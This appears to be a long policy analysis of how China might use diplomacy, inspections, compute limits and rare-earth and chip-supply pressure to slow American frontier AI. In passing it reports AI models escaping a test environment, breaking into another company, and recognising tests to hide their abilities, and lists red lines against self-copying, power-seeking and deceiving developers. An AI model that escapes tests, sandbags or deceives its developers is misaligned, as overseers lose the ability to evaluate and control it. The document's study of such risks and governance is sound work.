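Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would go to war to stop another from doing something that seemed harmless. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction and so assign a low probability to catastrophe, and nuclear weapons make any war much worse. But the researchers think a government might go to war if a rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Some strategists have proposed deterrence through sabotage, known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on governments being willing to act before a rival gets that far.

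### What the simple rule leaves out

Several American companies are close to the frontier, so stopping one project might delay the danger only until another caught up. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. They expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, though few organisations can build frontier models today.

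If Beijing stopped an American project, other developers could take its place, including Chinese companies, whose public models are only months behind. Stopping it might therefore remove little of the risk if Beijing let Chinese projects continue.

A delay also helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. Delaney therefore values a negotiated slowdown partly by the chance that the extra time would allow people to solve the alignment problem. If the developers learned nothing about safety, they would face the same risk a year later. An attack might increase the risk, because it could persuade the American government that national survival depended on speed. It could also drive the work into secret facilities, where outsiders would find it harder to check for danger.

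Finally, Beijing may use extinction risk as a pretext for older aims. A measure that set back American AI would also help Chinese companies and weaken China's main rival. If Beijing valued those benefits at more than 1.5 in the example above, coercion would be worthwhile even if it saw no risk of extinction. Taiwan is the most serious case, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Werner warns that Chinese leaders who took the threat of Western AI dominance seriously might try to seize the island pre-emptively. But Beijing claimed Taiwan long before AI mattered, so if it attacked in the name of AI safety, that would be poor evidence that it feared extinction.

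The terms a government would accept in return for stopping may be better evidence of its motive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that tries to avoid a preventive attack by showing that it would not use a decisive advantage against its rival's sovereignty. A credible promise of that kind could satisfy a Chinese government that feared American domination, but not one that feared extinction, because Americans with the best intentions could still lose control of their AI. A government that feared extinction would keep demanding limits on what American companies built, and would have good reason to accept the same limits on Chinese companies.

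## Diplomatic options: bilateral talks, international bodies and a negotiated halt

A frightened government would probably begin with diplomacy, the only method Beijing has openly used with other governments over AI safety. So far it has agreed to talk, to keep people in charge of nuclear launches and to set up a channel for warnings. It hasn't agreed to any limit on what Chinese or American companies may build, and there is no public record of it asking for one.

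### The first talks and the nuclear understanding

In November 2023 Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, agreed that their governments would discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation, which suggests that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with Washington. The two governments held no second meeting on AI before Biden left office.

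Biden and Xi reached a firmer result in Lima on November 16, 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment, but it covers only the final decision and includes no inspections. AI could still run warning systems or advise the person who decides, so a faulty system could mislead a leader into launching missiles. Neither government was known to be planning to let a machine launch its weapons, so both gave up little by making the promise.

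Two months earlier, about 60 countries had endorsed a non-binding plan in Seoul for the military use of AI, which also called for human control of nuclear weapons. China attended the meeting but did not endorse the plan. Beijing may have objected to other parts of it, or may have been saving the concession for Washington, which could offer more in return.

### Three summits and two sets of records

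Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. He and Xi talked about AI guardrails but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, September 2026). Four days after the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the visit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure how much the new channels would achieve.

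Washington made the first specific proposal on September 20, when the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Export controls on chips were not part of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The AI talks took place during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Combining the two gives AI regular attention from senior officials, but also makes it easy for either side to trade safety measures for concessions on tariffs or soybeans.

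On September 24, the day of the White House meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's remarks that day don't support Trump's claim about China's position. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports Xi saying that both countries have a responsibility to keep AI development under human control.

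The two governments' written results from that summit match closely. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents as the seventh of eight items. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), includes the same dialogue and channel, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

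The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The Chinese list uses the term "AI" and mentions no such agreement. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so his later remark that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence is not evidence that they discussed machines far more capable than people.

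The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 differ much more. Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a second agreement, that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes neither agreement. In it, Xi calls for closer communication to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks.

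| Meeting | Chinese official record | American or press account | What has followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to hold government talks on AI | Discussion of guardrails, but nothing signed | AI talks alongside trade talks in September |
| Washington, September | AI Dialogue, incident channel, planned military memorandum | The same dialogue and channel, plus the new name | Talks on setting up the channel |
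| Shenzhen, November | Closer communication, AI under human control | "Minimum guardrails", humans in military decisions | No published text or procedure |

Bessent first said the military agreement meant that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that no major operation should begin without a human. Under the first version, a commander could be involved without being in control, for example by approving a machine's list of a hundred targets in one minute. Under the second, an AI system could choose targets once a person had started the operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Beijing published the 2024 nuclear commitment, so its silence on this agreement is a reason to treat it as a conversation until a text appears.

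Plans for the incident channel are firmer because both governments have confirmed it in writing, but there is no sign that it is operating. On November 10 Bessent said that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether November's exchange took place separately from the leaders' meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

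These summits are only modest evidence of what Xi believes. He called for human control in September and again in November, which fits level 2, the belief that loss of control is possible someday. But the most practical measure was an American idea, and even a government with no fear of extinction would have had good diplomatic reasons to accept it.

### The Shanghai organisation and the United Nations

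China has put more effort into multilateral bodies. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with its headquarters in Shanghai, and Xi announced its creation there a year later. Li said it would promote cooperation on innovation, help countries that are behind in AI, and coordinate rules. Nothing China has announced would let the organization inspect a laboratory, limit a training run or punish a company.

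China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the 2026 Shanghai conference, most of them in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026). The number of partnerships may differ from the organisation's membership. There is no sign that the United States has joined.

The organisation looks much more like a campaign for influence than an agreement to make frontier models safer. A safety agreement would have to include the countries that build those models, mainly the United States and China. A campaign for influence would instead seek many members that want cheap models, training and computing power, and would benefit from having its headquarters in China. A government that saw AI only as a strategic industry would also have founded the organisation, so its existence is little evidence that China's leaders fear AI.

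The organisation could still become useful for safety. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit training, developers might move their work to countries outside the agreement, and an organisation with members across Asia and Africa could help prevent that. Members could also report incidents involving the Chinese open-weight models that many of them use.

At the United Nations, China has emphasized helping developing countries build up their AI capabilities. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on this, which more than 140 countries sponsored, including the United States. A year later, with China's support, the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The panel can assess whether human extinction from AI is plausible, and Chinese leaders might take its findings seriously because China helped to create it, but the panel cannot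 make rules.

Only the UN Security Council can impose obligations on every country, and the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the council on AI risks the day before the September summit (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). A year earlier, Trump's science adviser told the council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. Beijing can therefore be fairly sure that its calls for UN rules won't lead to strict ones.

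### Unofficial dialogues

Unofficial talks let scientists work out the details of an agreement before officials have to defend it. The clearest example on AI is a statement from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of a series that Andrew Yao helps to convene. Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI systems, including bans on copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving their developers. These limits are far more specific than anything Trump and Xi have published.

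Soviet and American scientists began meeting at the Pugwash conferences in 1957, and historians give those meetings some credit for later treaties on nuclear testing and missile defence. The meetings helped because some of the scientists advised their governments and brought technical answers home. Beijing could get more from today's AI dialogues by sending people who train frontier models and officials from the institutes that test them, and by giving them a specific question, such as which AI incidents should trigger a warning. This would require little from Beijing, and it could disown the results.

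These meetings risk attracting people who already agree. The Americans who attend tend to be more worried about extinction than the White House is, and the Chinese participants may be more worried than the Standing Committee. Each side could then return with too hopeful a view of the other government.

### Making incident warnings work

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. Two incidents from 2026 show why this is hard to decide. OpenAI's models broke into another American company, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 evaded the limits of a British test environment. A rule that covered only damage in the other country would not have required a warning in either case, while a rule that covered any escape from a test would have required one in both and would often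 make companies describe their failures to a foreign rival.

A useful warning explains how a model escaped, which also reveals what the model can do. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which governments negotiated within months of Chernobyl, offers a partial solution. It requires a country to report the time, place and nature of a radioactive release that may cross a border, but not to reveal secret details of its reactors. An AI version could require a government to say when a model escaped, which systems it reached, whether copies had left the developer's control and how others could recognise its activity.

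An emergency channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A model might copy itself in minutes, so a channel would be nearly useless if leaders first had to decide whether to talk. Technical emergency teams with standing permission to reply and regular drills would work better. This is probably the most achievable remaining step, but a warning only helps if people can still contain the system.

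### Testing each other's models

Joint testing could start by comparing methods. Each country's institutes could run the same tests on the same open-weight model and compare results. This would reveal no secrets, because anyone can download the model. Differences in the results would show where one side's tests missed something.

The most important models to test are closed or unreleased, and testing them would demand more of American companies, whose best models are closed. These companies would fear that Chinese testers might learn how to copy a model or break its safeguards. Each developer could instead run the other country's tests on its own premises while a trusted third country watches. Passing would still be limited evidence of safety, because some models recognise tests and hide their abilities, as China's official safety framework acknowledges.

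### Accusing a developer by name

Beijing could name an American company or model as a danger to human survival, publish its evidence and demand access. China ran a similar campaign against Japan, which began releasing treated water from the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant into the sea in August 2023. China accused Japan of endangering the whole world, banned its seafood and demanded independent monitoring. After a year, Japan agreed that experts from China and other countries could take samples under the International Atomic Energy Agency.

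The campaign won some access, but many foreigners doubted China's motive. The agency had already found that the releases met international safety standards, and in November 2025 China stopped buying Japanese seafood again during a dispute about Taiwan. An accusation against OpenAI or Anthropic would raise the same suspicion, especially because it would help Chinese competitors.

Chinese diplomats could strengthen their case by quoting American developers' own staff, which would be more persuasive than quoting the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*. ABC News cites a senior safety researcher at Anthropic who put the chance that AI will "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%. American officials would reply that Chinese models had also escaped tests and that Chinese companies gave their models to everyone.

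The accusation would therefore be much stronger if Beijing also offered to admit inspectors to a Chinese laboratory on the same terms. Without that offer, it would probably rally American politicians behind the company. The accusation could also end the new dialogue, so Beijing has reason to wait until quiet requests have failed.

### A shared laboratory

Some researchers propose that rival governments build the most advanced AI together, usually with the European physics laboratory CERN as the model. In the most ambitious version, countries pool chips and scientists in one international project and ban everyone else from training models above a certain size. Since every member would own the result, members would not have to fear losing a race to each other. The project could also stop for safety reasons without helping a rival.

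A negotiated halt would be extremely hard to agree on. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities, and offered to give up its own bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, saw the proposal as a way to keep it behind and demanded that the Americans disarm first. In talks on AI, Beijing would probably ask whether American companies had to hand over their strongest models before or after China accepted inspectors.

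American law and policy also obstruct joint AI development. When the two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. Even if the two countries built a superintelligence together, it could still escape human control. A joint laboratory that only studied how to control AI would be easier to set up, because it wouldn't need either country's best model. But methods that make models more obedient also make them more useful, so the laboratory's work might speed up the AI race.

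### What a training limit would count

A limit on frontier training needs a quantity that inspectors can measure. The usual choice is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × seconds of training

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, one chip would perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The power figures below are based on 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

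| Limit in operations | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 405 megawatts |

A stricter limit on training runs is safer but harder to check, because smaller runs need fewer chips. The largest known runs had passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a data centre that draws 40 megawatts, but not 290 chips in an ordinary office building. MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, has proposed capping runs at 10²⁴ operations and monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach that cap.

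Inspectors would start with the few factories that make advanced chips and follow serial numbers to the data centres. They would then have to check how the chips were being used, because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Chips that train a large model together usually exchange far more data than chips that serve users, so inspectors could restrict the fast connections between groups of chips. Restricting these connections works less well when a model trains by producing huge numbers of answers and learning from the best ones, since much of that work resembles ordinary use.

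The limit would also weaken over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after three years a run of 10²⁶ operations would achieve what now takes 27 times as many. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research, which is much harder to inspect than chips.

### Why each side would fear cheating

American officials would worry about chips they could not count, including smuggled ones and those that Huawei makes. They would also worry that the Party could order a company to train models in secret and punish anyone who reported it. American newspapers, courts and employees make secrets harder to keep, so an agreement might constrain the United States more than China in practice.

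Chinese officials would worry about the size of the American industry. In Epoch AI's 2025 sample, the United States had five times as much AI supercomputing power as China. If Americans secretly kept using a tenth of theirs during a halt, China would have to hide half of its own to match them. American companies also have stronger models than they have released, so outsiders wouldn't know how advanced those companies already were when they promised to stop.

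Repeated inspections would help. If each quarterly inspection had an independent 40% chance of catching a secret project, a project lasting a year would escape all four about 13% of the time, but one that needed only a quarter would escape 60% of the time. The agreement's effectiveness therefore depends on how quickly a country could finish a dangerous model after breaking the rules, and chips already in place make that time short.

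International inspectors already visit China's chemical plants, including commercial ones, under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They can check for banned substances without learning a company's most valuable secrets. Inspecting AI developers could expose more, because a trained model is itself the secret and fits on a few disks.

### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Trump is currently the main American obstacle. BigGo Finance reports that he endorsed minimum guardrails but said the same day that he would not let strong rules hold the technology back, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) likewise contrasts his position with Xi's. Bessent gave a strategic reason, arguing that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that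 the value they place on AI in their rivalry makes strong joint action very difficult.

American sceptics can add that China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen, so a halt that depended on regular meetings could fail over disputes unrelated to AI.

Beijing's strongest objection is that a limit could freeze the American lead. American companies would keep better models and more chips if both countries simply stopped, and China would be accepting a permanent disadvantage if each country kept its present share of computing power. China has refused for years to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. That refusal may be softening, since Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin announced agreements on nuclear risks in November, according to Scripps News'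 *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

Export controls strengthen the objection. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute remains unresolved. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators had already attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to a fear of falling behind. They would probably see a proposed halt as another way to hold China back. They could also point out that Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance.

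A fairer design would set the same ceiling for both countries and require companies to lock away, under joint supervision, any model trained above it. This would take away most of the American advantage, so American leaders are unlikely to accept it unless they are frightened too.

Beijing could begin with a voluntary pause, which needs no treaty. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and invited others to do the same. Britain and the United States joined that autumn, and the pause lasted until the Soviets resumed testing in September 1961. China could make a similar offer now that Anthropic has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. It could hold back one of its own companies for the same period, invite observers and promise to continue for as long as the leading American developers did. Either side could break such a pause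 overnight, but by making the offer China would give up some progress of its own and learn whether Washington was willing to respond.

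## Economic options: materials, markets and cheap models

If Washington ignored such an offer, Beijing could turn to economic pressure. In 2025 it stopped production at foreign car factories within weeks by holding back a few obscure metals. AI companies are a harder target because they buy very little from China directly. A shortage would reach them only through a chipmaker, an equipment supplier or a power company, and the chips they already own would keep running.

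### The rare-earth controls of April 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and permanent magnets account for about 95% of their use by value. The magnets go into car motors, hard disks, cooling fans and the machines that position silicon wafers during chipmaking. In 2024 China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*.

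The United States mined 51,000 tons of rare earths in 2025, against China's 270,000, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). But it imports all the scarcer heavy rare earths it uses, and all the terbium it imported from 2021 to 2024 came from China, according to *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, a US Geological Survey summary (Johnston, 2026).

On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, China began to require export licences for seven elements: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The commerce ministry's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (MOFCOM, 2025) covers metals, alloys, oxides, some magnets, and the "targets" chipmakers use to deposit thin films of metal. Exporters must apply to the ministry for a licence whatever the destination, and customs officers hold any shipment they have doubts about until the exporter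 answers their questions.

Chinese law gives the ministry up to 45 working days to decide on a licence, so a factory with a month's supply of magnets could run out even if the ministry meant to approve everything. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers cut production or temporarily closed plants. Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week in May. Licensing also lets officials favour one country over another without announcing it. Exports recovered as the ministry granted licences, but more for some countries than others. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that the United States received 17 tons of Chinese yttrium in the eight months after the controls began, down from 333 tons in the eight months before. In November 2025 magnet shipments to Europe were 60% higher than a year earlier, while American imports were 11% lower.

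Beijing used this pressure, its most effective form of economic pressure, to obtain American technology. By July 2025 Washington had lifted new restrictions on chip-design software and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chip in China again, giving Chinese developers access to more computing power. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said the chip sales were part of the deal on magnets.

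### The October controls and the truce

The second round went much further. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign companies to get Chinese permission before shipping listed magnets, sputtering targets and components from one foreign country to another. The rule applied if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of a product's value, so $10 worth would be enough in a $10,000 component. Each supplier had to give the next buyer a declaration of the Chinese content. Chinese inspectors couldn't check factories in Taiwan or Germany, but the ministry could cut off supplies to a company it caught lying.

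Under Notice 61, officials would also decide case by case whether to allow exports for research on AI with potential military uses, and for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, advanced memory chips and the equipment to produce them. They would normally refuse exports for foreign armed forces. These rules would have given Beijing some control over supplies to the factories that make nearly every frontier developer's chips.

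Most of the notice never took effect. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, and on October 30 he and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl and suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies.

The two governments described the truce differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said that China would effectively eliminate its current and proposed controls on rare earths. But China kept its April licensing requirements, although the ministry began giving some exporters general licences that cover many shipments.

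On November 9, 2026, the day before its suspension of new rare-earth controls was due to end, China extended it by two months, to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension covers controls on five more rare earths, some processing technology, and some battery and graphite materials, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Trump and Xi did not resolve the rare-earth dispute at their Shenzhen summit ten days after the extension, but BigGo Finance reports that they agreed to keep the wider trade truce.

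### Stated motives and likely triggers

China officially justifies nearly all its material controls on national security grounds, sometimes also citing its duty to prevent the spread of weapons, but their timing suggests a more specific reason.

| Chinese measure | Stated motive | American or allied action just before |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, July 2023 | National security | Dutch limits on chipmaking machines, three days earlier |
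| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States, December 2024 | National security and non-proliferation | New American chip controls, one day earlier |
| Investigation of Nvidia, December 2024 | Suspected breach of competition law | The same chip controls, one week earlier |
| Licences for tungsten, indium and three other metals, February 2025 | National security and non-proliferation | New American tariffs, the same day |
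| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | National security and non-proliferation | Trump's worldwide tariffs, two days earlier |
| Rare-earth rules for foreign-made goods, October 2025 | National security | The wider American blacklist, ten days earlier |

Neither rare-earth notice mentions people losing control of AI. Outside analysts explain the controls in terms of trade, weapons and industry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* treats the mineral bans as retaliation for American technology controls. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under the commerce ministry, comes closest to describing a wider purpose. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), he says the controls protect national security and help prevent greater international instability. That could include dangerous AI, but he was talking about supply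 chains.

A government that wanted to stop reckless foreign developers (level 4) could quite easily adapt Notice 61 to refuse materials for chips that would go into training runs above a certain size, unless the developer admitted inspectors. This condition would be much better evidence of fear than another magnet shortage, particularly if it also applied to Chinese developers. It would be hard to enforce, because a developer can rent chips that someone else bought.

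### How a shortage would reach a data centre

Gallium looks like an ideal source of leverage for China. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) reports that China made 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025, while Japan and Russia together made about 9,000 kilograms, less than half of what American companies use. Gallium compounds go into the lasers that send data between servers and into power electronics that waste less electricity, though AI processors themselves are mostly silicon.

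China's 2024 gallium ban did not cut American consumption, which rose slightly to about 19,000 kilograms in 2025. Imports more than doubled. Hart and Funaiole's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* traces most of the imported metal to countries that recover it from factory scrap, and also mentions smuggling under false labels. The price outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026. Even at that price, a year's American consumption would cost only about $35 million, so a higher price won't stop anyone from building a data centre. Only a physical shortage could, and American users ended 2025 with about nine weeks' stock.

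China suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, but it still bans sales for American military use. Hart and Funaiole found in May 2026 that hardly any Chinese gallium was reaching the United States despite the suspension. One supplier of gallium arsenide said Beijing had not yet approved any permits for its American customers. Hart and Funaiole suggest four possible reasons, none of which is fear of uncontrolled AI: a backlog of applications, concern about military use, help for Chinese chip companies, and bargaining power.

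The germanium ban had almost no effect on data centres. Their optical fibre is made with germanium dioxide and tetrachloride, but the United States had mainly bought germanium metal from China. Tolcin (2026) estimates in *Germanium* that American imports of the metal fell by 67% in 2025, while imports of the dioxide rose by 55%. Belgium and Canada had supplied 94% of the dioxide over the previous four years. The ban therefore did more harm to makers of infrared lenses, who use the metal.

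Yttrium and tungsten are less famous but may matter more to AI. Yttrium coatings protect the inside of chipmaking machines and the blades of gas turbines, which power a growing number of data centres. Jackson, Lampert and colleagues report that one chip industry source rated the severity of the yttrium shortage nine out of ten. But the head of a small American chipmaker told them to expect slower production and higher costs, not immediate shutdowns. Tungsten forms tiny electrical contacts inside chips. Bazilian, Matisek and Owens say in *China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint* (2026) that the tungsten gas chipmakers use was still available in July, but that approving a new supplier takes 18 to 24 months.

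Some shortages mainly affect parts of the chip industry other than AI. The Taipei Times (2026) reported in February that American chipmakers were running low on scandium, which they need mainly for the chips in 5G phones and base stations. Other shortages spread through a third country. China tightened controls on exports to Japan in January 2026, in a dispute that began over Taiwan. According to TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026), Japan's imports of yttrium oxide, which coats parts of chipmaking equipment, fell to roughly a fifth of their level two years before. Japanese companies supply much of the world's chipmaking equipment, so the dispute could eventually affect American AI companies even though it wasn't about them.

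Data centres also need transformers, switchgear and batteries. China makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Graphite forms one electrode of these batteries, and *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold* puts China's share of American graphite imports at nearly half. The suspended October controls cover graphite electrodes, battery materials and the machines that make them. They cover only the most energy-dense finished batteries, which data centres rarely use, but Beijing could extend them to ordinary storage batteries and transformers. American developers would then pay more to Korean or Japanese suppliers, and some new sites would open late.

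A delayed site is still a limited setback. If a developer's computing power would normally double every year, and a perfect embargo stopped all new chips for six months, the developer would end that period with 71% of the computing power it had planned. It would also still have all its models and researchers. If the danger comes from research on existing machines, as it might once AI systems can improve AI systems, the embargo would do little to reduce it. The effect would also be delayed, because advanced chips take several months to make and those already in production would still arrive.

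### Refusing American chips and investigating their makers

China can also put pressure on foreign companies by restricting their access to its market. In May 2023 its internet regulator, the CAC, barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from Micron, an American memory-chip maker, citing cybersecurity risks. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. It later discouraged purchases of other Nvidia chips.

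Boycotting Nvidia's chips is a poor way for China to slow American AI. Nvidia earned about 13% of its revenue in China in the year to January 2025, so losing that market hurt the company, but other buyers wanted more chips than it could supply. Nvidia and its competitors depend on the same few factories. If Chinese companies stop ordering Nvidia's chips, those factories can make more for American laboratories. The boycott slows Chinese developers instead, at least until Huawei can replace the missing chips.

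China can also threaten foreign companies with fines and delays by investigating them. In September 2025 its market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law after buying Mellanox, whose technology connects the chips in large data centres. In October it opened a case against Qualcomm, which makes phone chips. Beijing used these investigations, like the magnets, as something to trade. According to Fortune (2025), the White House said the Busan deal would end such investigations.

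Frontier developers are less exposed to Chinese economic pressure than their suppliers are. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Beijing has no sales to cut off. Elon Musk is an exception because he controls a frontier AI company and also runs Tesla, whose largest factory is in Shanghai. Pressure on him would be unusually precise, but it would help his American competitors.

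### Keeping researchers and companies at home

American laboratories depend heavily on people who grew up in China. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States.

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that they might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. A wider ban on emigration would deprive American companies of new Chinese graduates, but it would take years to have much effect, because the experienced researchers already live abroad. It would also keep Chinese safety researchers away from the unofficial talks that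 might lead to an agreement.

The state can also stop Chinese companies from selling technology. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled exports, which gave it a veto over the sale of TikTok. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, complied with rules on technology exports and foreign investment. Blocking a sale like that keeps one product and its engineers out of an American company, but the company can usually build or buy something similar.

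China's merger reviews also cover deals between foreign companies that do business there. Intel abandoned its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower in 2023 after failing to get Chinese approval. China could use these reviews to block a merger that would strengthen an AI supplier, but not to stop that supplier from expanding on its own.

### Free models as economic pressure

Without China's open-weight models, some of their users would probably pay American developers. A hypothetical developer earns $40 billion a year from models that cost $20 billion to run, which leaves $20 billion for research. If free competitors force it to cut prices by 30% and its customers use the models as much as before, its revenue falls to $28 billion and only $8 billion is left. If the lower prices double use, revenue rises to $56 billion and running costs to $40 billion, which leaves $16 billion.

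This idea got a rough test in January 2025, when a cheap and capable open model from DeepSeek alarmed investors. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. But within weeks, the largest American technology companies announced plans to spend more on AI, and Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. Investors who expect enormous returns will tolerate years of low profits, and cheap models may even persuade them that the market will be larger.

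If anyone can download a free model as capable as last year's best, a developer can charge a high price only for something better, and only until the next free model catches up. This may push American companies to release models sooner and test them less. Chinese developers face this pressure too, since they have to fund their own research while giving away their best models.

Giving away models that nobody can recall might reduce extinction risk if only the world's most advanced model were dangerous and lost profits delayed foreign developers in building it. If a somewhat weaker model could also escape control or help someone make a biological weapon, the same policy would spread the danger to thousands of places that neither Beijing nor Washington can inspect. Leaders at level 3 would have to be very sure of the first case before using free models against foreign developers.

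### Whether pressure would slow Washington

The table compares the tools. The entries are rough judgements, since nobody has used any of these tools to stop an AI project.

| Tool | Speed | Precision | Harm to China | Substitutes | Risk of a faster race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths and magnets | Weeks for factories, months for AI | Low | High if America retaliates | Stockpiles, then new refineries over years | High |
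| Gallium and germanium | Months | Low to medium | Low | Scrap, smuggling, new plants from 2027 | Medium |
| Batteries and electrical equipment | Months | Medium | High, as both are large exports | Other Asian suppliers | Medium |
| Refusing American chips | Slow | Very low | High for Chinese developers | Other buyers | Low |
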